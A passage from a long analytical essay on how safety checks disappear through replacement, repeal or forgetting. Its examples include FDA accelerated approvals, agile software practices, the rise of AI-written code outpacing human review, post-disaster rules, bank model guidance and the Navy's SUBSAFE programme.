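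In November 2020 the FDA consulted a committee of outside experts. Ten of the 11 voted against treating the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. FDA officials also concluded that the trials did not convincingly show a benefit, but in June 2021 they granted accelerated approval, using plaque removal as the surrogate endpoint. According to a committee member and his co-author quoted in Healio (2021), the FDA had never asked the committee to vote on this basis for approval and had told it that accelerated approval was not under consideration. Three committee members resigned in protest.

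Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021), in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, gave the FDA's reasons for the approval. The law requires only that a benefit be reasonably likely. Aducanumab clearly reduced plaque in every trial, and greater reductions generally went with slower decline, for aducanumab and similar drugs. The FDA would require another trial. Meanwhile, patients were losing mental abilities they would not regain, and many told the agency they would accept some uncertainty to get a drug sooner. The main risk was swelling or bleeding in the brain, which appeared on the scans of 41% of patients on the drug and 10% of those on placebo, usually without symptoms.

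According to Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA*, seven of the advisers replied that more than two dozen treatments based on the amyloid theory had shown no meaningful benefit in late-stage trials. Dunn and colleagues thought the earlier antibodies had failed because they removed little or no plaque. The FDA's own statistical reviewer rejected the new analysis, partly because Biogen had designed the trials to measure mental decline, not plaque.

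The two large trials were a partial test of the surrogate. Aducanumab removed plaque in both but slowed decline in only one, which is hard to explain if removing plaque is enough. The FDA suggested that patients in the two trials differed in how fast their disease progressed and how many doses they received. It also found that patients with more of the drug in their bodies did better in both trials. These explanations may be right, but officials looked for them after seeing the results, when it is easier to find one that fits.

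Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year and wanted one of the biggest drug launches ever, according to internal documents described in *Congressional Report Exposes Flaws in Alzheimer's Drug Approval, Demands Reform*. Investigators for two House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the company and the FDA in 12 months. An internal FDA review found this collaboration unusually close in some respects. The contacts may have made officials more sympathetic to Biogen, but patients may have too, and the published record does not separate the two influences.

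In 2022 Medicare restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in certain trials. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether the drug worked. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid plaque, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit the same year. That result supports the FDA's choice of surrogate, but not its decision to change the basis for approval without asking its advisers.

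### An open trade, with some erosion

Accelerated approval is less able to catch useless drugs than requiring a trial that measures survival. Regulators and lawmakers knowingly accepted that loss to get drugs to patients sooner, so it was not erosion. People can reasonably call the aducanumab decision a bad one, but it was deliberate too, because critics had put their objections on record and officials overruled them.

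The overdue trials are closer to erosion. The FDA agreed to let companies sell drugs before finishing these trials, but with planned completion dates. A trial that finishes ten years late leaves patients with much less protection than the agency originally accepted.

The standard for a good enough surrogate can also slip. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, because it increased production of the protein dystrophin. The review team thought the increase was too small to predict a benefit. The head of the drug centre overruled the team, citing the lack of treatments and arguing that without approval the company could not afford to continue its research. The confirmatory trial, due in 2021, was still unfinished when HHS OIG reviewed the case. By then the FDA had approved three more drugs with similar effects on the same surrogate. A reviewer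 of one of them saw no clear evidence that it met the standard, but felt bound by the earlier approvals. NASA's decisions to accept damaged O-rings became precedents in a similar way, although NASA could at least inspect the O-rings after each flight.

HHS OIG found serious concerns of this kind in three of the 24 approvals it reviewed: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. The sample doesn't represent all accelerated approvals, because the inspector general chose ten of the 24 after interviewees had named them as concerning. Still, the review found no comparable problems in the other 21, which is evidence against decay across the whole pathway.

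### The 2022 law and the one-trial default

A law signed on December 29, 2022 let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Companies must report on their trials every six months, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The law also created a council of senior FDA officials to keep decisions consistent. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when HHS OIG closed it on May 18, 2026.

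The cancer drug Tazverik lost its accelerated approval in June 2026, six years after receiving it. In August the FDA approved Replimune's melanoma treatment Tudriqev after rejecting it twice. Tumours had shrunk in 24% of 91 patients, and the confirmatory trial was already under way, which the new law allows the FDA to require. But full survival results are not due until 2030, and Asianet Newsable reports that Replimune expected the cash it had to last only into early 2027. A company in that position may need revenue from the drug to fund the trial that tests whether it works.

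In April 2026, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses drug prices, called for better-chosen surrogates, mandatory advisory meetings and stronger enforcement of trial requirements. The National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed research group, replied that the pathway was "largely working as intended" (Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026)).

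Reforms to accelerated approval do not apply to surrogates used in regular approvals. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of a surrogate, according to a JAMA study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A company with a regular approval does not have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires.

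In February 2026 the FDA also changed its default requirement for approving a drug from two main trials to one, along with supporting evidence such as data on how the drug works. The commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, acknowledged that a second trial reduces false positives in theory, but argued that modern biology offers other ways to be confident (BioSpace's *It’s Official* (2026)).

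How much the second trial matters depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose one in ten does, a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time, and a useless drug passes by luck 2.5% of the time. If the FDA requires one successful trial, 20% of the drugs it approves will be useless. If it requires two, fewer than 1% will be. If half of all candidates work, only about 3% of the drugs approved after one trial will be useless, so good supporting evidence could largely make up for the missing second trial. Aducanumab shows the risk of requiring only one, however, because if Biogen had run only the more successful of its two large trials, the FDA would have had no failed trial to weigh against it.

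The policy may change little in practice, because one trial had already been enough for 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre in 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The policy can also apply to accelerated approvals, although analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected the FDA to keep asking for more evidence when a trial uses a short-term surrogate. By July the agency had new leaders, and BioPharma Dive was watching the next approvals for signs of how flexible those leaders would be (*5 FDA decisions to watch in the third quarter of 2026*, 2026).

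## Replacement or erosion: agile methods and software documentation

The FDA's leaders argued that modern biology could partly replace a second trial, and software developers have made a similar case about paperwork. In the 1970s and 1980s, managers of large software projects called for long specifications and formal code inspections. Most commercial teams have since dropped both, saving time and money in a very competitive industry. They also adopted cheaper checks that served some of the same purposes, so what looks like erosion was partly replacement.

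### Three ways for a check to disappear

A costly check can disappear because a cheaper one replaces it, because the mistakes it caught have become cheap to fix, or because nobody would pay for it. In the cost rule, c < p·d·L, a replacement finds as large a share of the faults (d) at a lower cost (c), while cheaper repairs reduce the damage (L). If neither of these has happened and the check used to be worth its cost, people have probably just stopped paying for it.

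Suppose one in ten changes to a program has a fault, and inspecting a change costs $2,000 and finds 60% of faults. If the maker ships the program on a chip and each missed fault costs $100,000 to fix, inspection saves an average of $6,000 per change before its own cost. If the program runs a website and the company can undo a bad change for $5,000, inspection saves only $300, and the company should drop it. But if one fault in 100 does $10 million of damage that nobody can undo, for instance by leaking customers' records, inspection saves about $6,300 per change even for the website.

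One way to find out which of the three explanations is right is to apply the old check to a random sample of work that has passed the new process. A budget won't show this. If inspectors find few faults, the new process has replaced the old one, at least for common faults. If they find many faults that would have cost less to fix after release than to look for, errors have become cheap. If they find many expensive faults, the company has stopped paying for a check it still needs. The engineers who repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat did much the same.

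Documents can also be tested by asking engineers who did not write a program why it works as it does, and timing how long they take to find out. Each purpose the old practice served needs its own test, because a substitute may serve one purpose well and another not at all.

### Specifications and inspections

Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970) described a sequence of stages that ran from requirements through analysis, design, coding and testing to operation. Royce, who had worked on spacecraft software, warned that simply following the stages in order "is risky and invites failure". His remedies included extensive documentation. He thought 30 pages were enough to specify $5 million of hardware, but that $5 million of software needed about 1,500. Good documents would let people other than the author find a program's mistakes, operate it and later redesign it.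 Without them, he wrote, even a modest change generally meant throwing the existing software away.

Royce also noted that customers would rather not pay for the extra steps and developers would rather not do them, so the pressure to skip documentation is much older than agile methods.

The American military could require software documentation by contract. The Department of Defense's *DOD-STD-2167A*, issued in 1988, called for a set of documents that gave the government insight into a contractor's work. Its successor, *Software Development and Documentation* (1994), was more flexible about form, and let developers keep information in software tools, or even in handwritten notes, if others could retrieve it. But developers had to record the reasons for key decisions, including the trade-offs considered, for whoever would maintain the program. The department cancelled this standard in 1998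 in favour of a nearly identical civilian one.

Inspections checked the designs and the code itself. Michael Fagan, an IBM engineer, had started out in hardware, and later recalled that a mistake cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out a procedure for software. About four people prepared individually, then met for at most two hours at a time under a trained moderator, usually from another project. One of them explained the design or code piece by piece while the group looked for errors, using checklists of common ones. They did not discuss solutions in the meeting. The author fixed the errors afterwards, and the moderator checked that this was done.

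In a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of all the errors discovered through the first six months of use. Testing found the rest, and users found none. In one case of systems programming, inspections found about two thirds. Both figures are probably too high, because the totals leave out errors that nobody had found yet. They also come from the method's inventor, who said that his IBM results were not representative of every situation.

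Fagan estimated that an inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours, and his hourly rates imply that this covered roughly a thousand lines. He argued that inspections were worth the time because fixing an error late cost 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early. The Aetna program was forecast to take 62 programmer days but took 46.5, including inspections. But he warned that immediate pressure would push inspections aside unless managers scheduled them like other important work.

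### What agile teams used instead

In 2001, Beck, Beedle and 15 other software developers published the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*. They preferred "working software over comprehensive documentation", though they added that documentation still had value. They also put responding to change ahead of following a plan. Scaled Agile Framework's *Agile Manifesto Principles* (2019) reprints a further principle, that face-to-face conversation is the best way to convey information within a team. Royce, by contrast, had thought a verbal record too intangible to base decisions on.

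Conversation would not have been enough without new tools. An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A team may have thousands of these tests. In continuous integration, developers add their work to the shared code at least daily, and a server runs the tests each time. If a test fails after someone changes 30 lines, the fault is probably in those lines or in how they affect other code. A colleague usually reads the change on screen before it goes in and comments or approves, which takes minutes or hours instead of a series of meetings. The team can release the change to a few users first and return to the previous version if errors increase.

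Agile methods made sense only once computing became cheap. Royce told his readers to look for dropped minus signs by eye because using a computer to find them was too expensive.

These practices covered some jobs of the old documents and inspections better than others.

| Job | Agile substitute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the program should do | Automated tests, talks with the customer | Cases nobody thought of |
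| Show the customer progress | Working software | Qualities a demonstration won't reveal, such as security |
| Find mistakes before release | Tests and code review | Design faults spread across many small changes |
| Help a newcomer change the program | Readable code, tests, colleagues | What colleagues knew when they left |
| Record why the team chose a design | Notes attached to changes, if anyone writes them | Rejected options and the reasons against them |

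The last job is the hardest to cover. A test in a payroll program might check that overtime pay starts after 40 hours. The test will fail if someone changes the figure to 38, but it won't show whether 40 is a legal requirement, one customer's request or a guess. A design the team rejected leaves no trace in the code, so a later programmer may try it again.

### What studies of review and documentation found

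Lightweight review does a somewhat different job from inspection. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied it at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers and managers said its main purpose was to find defects, but only about one comment in eight concerned a defect, usually a small one. More comments were about making the code clearer or tidier, and reviewers also learned how their colleagues' code worked.

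Review still seems to prevent some defects. In a 2014 study of three large open-source systems, Shane McIntosh and his colleagues estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and those with low review participation had up to five. The comparison was observational, so rushed teams may simply have reviewed less and made more mistakes.

Missing explanations are a common complaint. In *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006), Thomas LaToza, Gina Venolia and Robert DeLine reported that 66% of the Microsoft developers they surveyed had serious trouble understanding the rationale behind a piece of code. In GitHub's 2017 survey of open-source users and contributors, 93% said they had encountered incomplete or outdated documentation, yet 60% of contributors said they rarely or never worked on documentation.

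The surveys don't show that agile methods caused the problem, because neither compared agile teams with others, and documents in the older style could be out of date too. But the complaints suggest that nothing has fully replaced the record of reasons. A team that writes this record spends time on it now, while the benefit goes to whoever changes the code years later, perhaps at another company.

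For ordinary commercial software, automated tests replaced much of the older methods of finding mistakes, and quick rollback limited the harm from many of the mistakes that remained. Recording why a design was chosen mostly went unfunded. The manifesto's signers stated their preference openly, so a team that followed them after considering what it would lose was pruning, while one that took the manifesto as permission to write nothing came closer to erosion.

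### Where heavy verification stayed

The main standard for aircraft software, by contrast, requires more checking when a failure could do more harm. Under DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them checked by someone other than the developer, while software with no effect on safety has none to meet. Developers of the critical software must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An engineer can therefore find out which requirement a line of code serves, though not necessarily why the requirement exists.

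The international standard IEC 62304 sets a similar scale for medical device software. If a failure could cause death or serious injury, the maker must document the detailed design of each unit of the program. Neither standard prohibits working in short cycles, so a team can use agile methods if it also produces the evidence.

Companies can't gain on a rival by dropping these documents, because a regulator can refuse to let the product be used without them, and the rival faces the same rule. The damage from a failure is also harder to undo, since rolling back a flight-control program doesn't reverse a crash. An aircraft may also fly for decades after its programmers have retired. It is hard to say how much of the checking would survive without the regulator, because the rules are strictest where failures are most dangerous.

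### A firm that doubled its output

AI tools have made writing code much faster, but people still need time to read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within 12 months. A pull request is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the shared code.

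By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level of early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Their median size also rose, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pull requests. AI's share of the increase is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The more cautious main estimate in He and colleagues is a rise of 1.46 times.

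Code review changed much more than the headline figure suggests.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Together with the table, this implies that people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, while roughly nine times as many went through with no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment.

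Changes that received a written human comment also took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. He and his colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the company had begun merging many more changes that immediately broke the product, developers would probably have had to undo more of them.

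A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes have a fault. Reviewers stop 50, and developers later revert ten of the 50 that get through. Now suppose reviewers stop only 20, so that 80 get through, but developers revert one in eight instead of one in five because AI makes it quick to write a repair. There are still ten reverts, although reviewers stop fewer than half as many faulty changes as before.

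He and colleagues estimate that a developer's bug fixes grew 2.6 times with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The extra fixes may have dealt with old faults, and AI's more uniform pull request titles made fixes easier to count. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature during the next two weeks. This is mildly reassuring about obvious faults, but the company's data did not cover outages or how hard the code had become to maintain.

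The revert rate is least useful for measuring the benefits that Bacchelli and Bird found most often in review, which were clearer code and colleagues who understood it. A team could lose both for years without reverting anything. To find out whether AI review had replaced human review, the company could have given experienced engineers a random sample of changes that only AI had reviewed, and counted the problems they found. Without such a test, we know how much the AI reviewers cover but not how well they find faults. The company chose automatic approval deliberately, but the fall in written comments looks more like erosion, because the target was based on merged changes and the study describes no decision to accept less thorough review.

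Human review of AI-written code is also patchy in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest. Only about 16% had a recorded review involving a person, though maintainers may have read some changes without leaving a comment.

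When people do review AI-written code, they may have to work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. At the company with the doubling target, the number of rounds did not differ, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

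*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how some open-source projects have responded with policies that generally permit AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, keep a person involved and take responsibility for the result. Projects with such policies have had more disclosure and longer review discussions, though projects that already cared about review may have been the most likely to adopt them.

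## Forgetting: how rules made after disasters weaken

People usually write safety rules soon after an accident, when everyone knows the reason for them. Their successors may know only that the rules take time and money to follow.

### Forgetting and repeal

Institutional forgetting happens when an organization weakens or stops following a rule because the people in charge no longer know what it was for. In a considered repeal, they know its purpose but decide that the danger has passed, that something else guards against it, or that the rule's burdens outweigh its benefits.

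Suppose a hospital has two nurses check every dose of a drug because a mix-up once killed a patient. Managers who drop the second check because the drug now comes in barcoded syringes are repealing the rule. If nobody remembers the mix-up and they drop the check because two nurses for one injection looks wasteful, they have forgotten why the rule exists, and their decision may turn out to be harmless only by luck.

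Forgetting can erode verification without anyone explaining away a warning sign, which normalization of deviance requires. It can also preserve useless rules, because a careful manager won't remove a rule when nobody can tell her what it is for.

### How the reasons get lost

Trevor Kletz, who became a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI in 1968, thought that most industrial accidents happened because people did not use what was already known. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he wrote, "Individuals learn but they leave the organisation, taking their knowledge with them" (quoted in Mellin and Bond, *Learning Lessons from Accidents*).

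Something similar happened to Kletz's own safety newsletter. Every month he described recent accidents at ICI and elsewhere, and by the mid-1970s about 2,500 copies went out, some of them to competitors. After he retired in 1982, his successor kept the newsletter going for 18 months, until he too retired. *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* (Kletz, 2008) reported that most of the incidents in the newsletter's 171 issues were still recurring. The end of the newsletter may not be the reason, since some accidents recurred while Kletz was still writing it.

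One issue, from January 1976, described a leak of liquefied petroleum gas. After a fire at Feyzin in France killed 18 people in 1966, the company where the leak later occurred had set strict standards for equipment handling the gas and spent £30,000 on improving one plant. The standards required two valves in series, or one valve and a blank. Someone later fitted a single brass valve of a type stocked for domestic water systems, and it leaked. The people who installed it, signed for it, used it and walked past it had noticed nothing wrong, although the fire had happened less than ten years earlier. Some of them may never have learned the rule.

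A rule can also remain in place after people forget the reason for it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers has republished a newsletter item about bolts that held part of a seal in place. After some of these bolts broke, engineers added spare ones, set 1/32 of an inch clear of the part so that its pulsing would not strain them. Nearly 25 years later, the main bolts broke again, and so did one of the spares. The gap had become too narrow or had closed completely, and nobody had checked it regularly. A mechanic who didn't know about the pulsing might have mistaken the small gap for a loose fit.

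To counter forgetting, Kletz recommended attaching a note to every instruction and standard to explain the reason for it. The note takes little effort to write when the rule is new, but it works only if someone reads it before changing the rule.

### Why prevention earns no credit

Even people who know the reason for a rule may find the rule hard to defend. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Managers who fell behind their targets pushed people to work harder, and people found the time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rose at first because machines and procedures take a while to deteriorate.

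Suppose a team spends 30 hours a week making parts, at one part an hour, and 10 hours maintaining its machines. If it stops the maintenance, output jumps from 30 parts a week to 40. If the machines then lose 2% of their productivity each week, output stays above the original 30 for 15 weeks. By then the team seems to have no time for maintenance, because resuming it would cut output from about 30 parts a week to 22.

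The manager who stopped the maintenance can point to 15 good weeks, while her predecessor could point only to breakdowns that didn't happen. The problem is worse for rules that prevent rare accidents. If an accident would happen on average once in 30 years without the rule, a manager who drops it and stays for five years has an 84% chance of leaving before one happens.

Outside pressure also fades. The Becker's Hospital Review article *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* describes how the media and the public move on, while an organization that has prevented a repeat comes to feel safe. The firms that pay to comply with a rule stay interested in it after the public has moved on, so lobbying against it gets easier.

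After the 2008 crisis, for example, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015 the head of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to raise the threshold, and in 2018 it did, to $250 billion. The bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that lower standards and less assertive supervision had hindered effective oversight. Congress remembered the crisis and debated the change openly, and there was a reasonable argument that a medium-sized bank needs less supervision than JPMorgan. But the change would probably have been much harder to pass in 2010.

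### Do the data show forgetting?

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies. They proposed that a serious error pushes a firm toward safety and away from innovation and efficiency, but that this effect weakens until new errors occur.

UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of all 146 firms that introduced an FDA-approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error, which could lead to a withdrawn drug, a refused approval or a new boxed warning on the label. Afterwards, these firms applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials,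 but this extra caution declined over time.

This fits the theory, but patents and trials don't measure what anyone remembers. A firm that has just withdrawn a drug may file fewer patents because it has less money, and may run more trials because the FDA wants them. It is also sensible for some of the extra effort to end when the emergency does. The better evidence for forgetting is that errors followed the decline in caution, although eight years is a short time to observe a cycle.

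Organizations that launch rockets seem to retain the lessons of failure fairly well. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) related the outcome of each orbital launch between 1957 and 2004 to the launching organization's earlier successes and failures. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes. They also forgot what they had learned from success faster than what they had learned from failure, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

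However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual statistical method in this field can find learning where there is none. The method predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. Between failures, the success total rises while the failure total stays the same, and every such stretch except perhaps the last ends in a failure. The method therefore tends to link more past successes with a higher risk of failure, and more past failures with a lower risk, even if every outcome is random.

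In the paper's example, the usual method seemed to show from liver transplant records that American hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but it produced an effect about twice as large from random data. A better method, which looked only at the most recent operations, found no direct evidence of learning. This makes Madsen and Desai's result less certain but does not refute it, because their controls may have reduced the problem. A later study, *Driven to Distraction*, calls the evidence on whether organizations learn from failure inconclusive and even conflicting.

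### Bridges that fell a generation apart

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents and noticed that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart. The Dee Bridge in England fell in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940. Several box girder bridges failed around 1970. Sibly and Walker suggested that 30 years might be long enough for a "communication gap" to open between generations of engineers.

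That interval is based on four gaps between dates. Unless the criteria for choosing the accidents were fixed in advance, it isn't surprising that a few of the 143 fall at regular intervals. The forensic engineer Sean Brady notes that Sibly and Walker offered the timing as a point for discussion, not as a serious observation.

The theory has also had one real test. In the 1990s the engineer Henry Petroski expected the next failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, but no completed bridge of that type suffered a catastrophic collapse. In American Scientist (2004), he counted as failures two footbridges, in London and Paris, that swayed alarmingly and had to close, though neither fell. If a swaying footbridge counts the same as the Tay Bridge collapse, which dropped a train and 75 passengers into the river, the theory will be hard to disprove in 2030.

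Sibly and Walker's account of how the bridge failures happened is more useful than their dates. In each case, something that hardly mattered in early bridges of a given type became critical as engineers built larger or lighter ones. In the 19th century John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed, and used stiffening trusses and extra cables to keep his own steady. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about wind and gradually left them out. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington Bridge. The bridge collapsed in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, and its replacement had stiffening trusses.

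Roebling had written down his reasons, so the knowledge was available. Other suspension bridges had also been moving in the wind during the 1930s. Omitting the trusses would count as a considered repeal if designers had calculated that a light deck would stay steady without them, but designers of the time did not take this kind of motion into account.

### Bank model guidance after 15 years

On April 17, 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, which had asked banks to list every model and review each at least once a year. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), lets the frequency of validation vary with the model. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although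 a footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices.

The regulators argue that the new guidance is proportionate because banks differ in size and in how they use models, so a practice that works at one may be ineffective at another. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks and so has a reason to welcome lighter rules, writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law and that many people found it too prescriptive. Other evidence of the problem comes from the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which says the agency had already clarified in 2025 that the guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

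The change is also less drastic than it looks. The regulators had already written into their rules in 2021 that they would not criticize banks merely for departing from guidance. The $30 billion size limit would not have excluded UBS or JPMorgan, which were both far larger. The new guidance also keeps effective challenge, so the regulators evidently remember the main lesson of 2008.

Loosening the guidance on bank models may have weakened the validators who apply it. A validator can more easily refuse to approve a trader's model if an examiner will criticize the bank for overruling her. JPMorgan's reviewers gave in to pressure in 2012 even though the stricter guidance was in force.

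SR 26-2 also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validating it, if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations, tells the people affected and sets suitable controls, such as limits on use. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation described a similar exception in 2005, but expected managers to set a date for the validation. SR 26-2's description of the exception doesn't mention a date, so a bank could keep using an unvalidated model indefinitely. The regulators may have left the date out deliberately, to avoid prescribing details, or they may not have considered why the earlier guidance included one.

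SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". For now, banks must choose their own controls for these systems, and in April the regulators planned to request information about them. Waiting may prevent a badly designed rule, but like the 2005 exception, it gives banks the most freedom with their newest models.

This is mostly a repeal, since the regulators announced what they were changing and gave reasons. But the reasons in the OCC's bulletin are general: supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in technology. A stronger case would list the errors that annual reviews had found and show that less frequent reviews would have caught them too. Examiners could still test the change by revalidating a random sample of models at large banks every year. If serious errors are no more common than before, the regulators removed the right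 requirements. If they are more common, or if banks keep using "urgent" models for years without validation, the new guidance has done more harm than the regulators expected.

### Microsoft's old key

In January 2002, after computer worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates sent all its employees a memo telling them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its developers and search the code for faults. In 2014 it broke up the separate group responsible for this effort and moved the work into other parts of the company.

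In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, a secret code that let them forge proof of identity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after this work led to a major outage. Microsoft had not set up automatic replacement or an alert for old keys that were still active. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

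The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. Other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the lapse was avoidable despite competition.

Microsoft's engineers surely knew why keys need replacing, so this was not simple forgetting. An outage angers customers at once, while an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. Stopping manual replacement for a few weeks might even have been sensible, and it would have been a considered decision if someone had recorded the risk of leaving old keys active, accepted it, and set a date for the automatic system. The board's findings suggest that nobody tracked the risk, which makes this a clearer case of erosion than the bank guidance.

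### Nuclear oversight since May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale, with final versions due by November 2026. The order also set an 18-month limit for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor. It told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation add to the risk of cancer, and to make its inspections of existing reactors less burdensome. It called for staff cuts, although it allowed the number of people working on licensing to grow. In June, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

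The order argues openly for these changes, so as a whole it is a repeal, whether or not it is a wise one. Only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and the order blames the agency for guarding against remote risks without considering the harm its caution could do. That harm is real, because if a delayed reactor keeps a coal plant running longer, people breathe more polluted air. Scientists also disagree about the effects of very small doses of radiation.

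The danger is that people forget the reasons for individual rules. Those who must rewrite a whole body of rules in 18 months will struggle to recover them all. When Alaska Airlines deliberately spaced out its maintenance visits in 1996, nobody separately considered what this meant for the jackscrew. The NRC was already trying to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants in 2001, when it let Davis-Besse keep running with a hole in its reactor head.

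After Davis-Besse, the NRC required plants to inspect their reactor heads regularly, including the bare metal. If it relaxes that requirement, it should be able to explain what else would reveal a hole like the one at Davis-Besse in time. A record without such holes would not be enough, because the inspections may be the reason for it. The NRC could also try a lighter inspection schedule at a few plants first and send a second team to repeat some of the inspections. The FAA made a rougher comparison over eight months before it restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates.

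## Verification that lasted: SUBSAFE and naval reactors

Some rules written after a disaster have lasted. The US Navy has run its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, since 1963 and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Its nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, dates from 1948 and reports no reactor accident. Both programmes faced tight budgets and schedules, and SUBSAFE weakened noticeably in the 1980s before the Navy repaired it.

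### Thresher and Scorpion

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A brazed joint in a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air pipes.

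Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that this did not delay the ship. Of those tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The Navy sent Thresher to sea despite this warning. The investigators also found that records of the work done on the submarine were incomplete or missing, according to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*.

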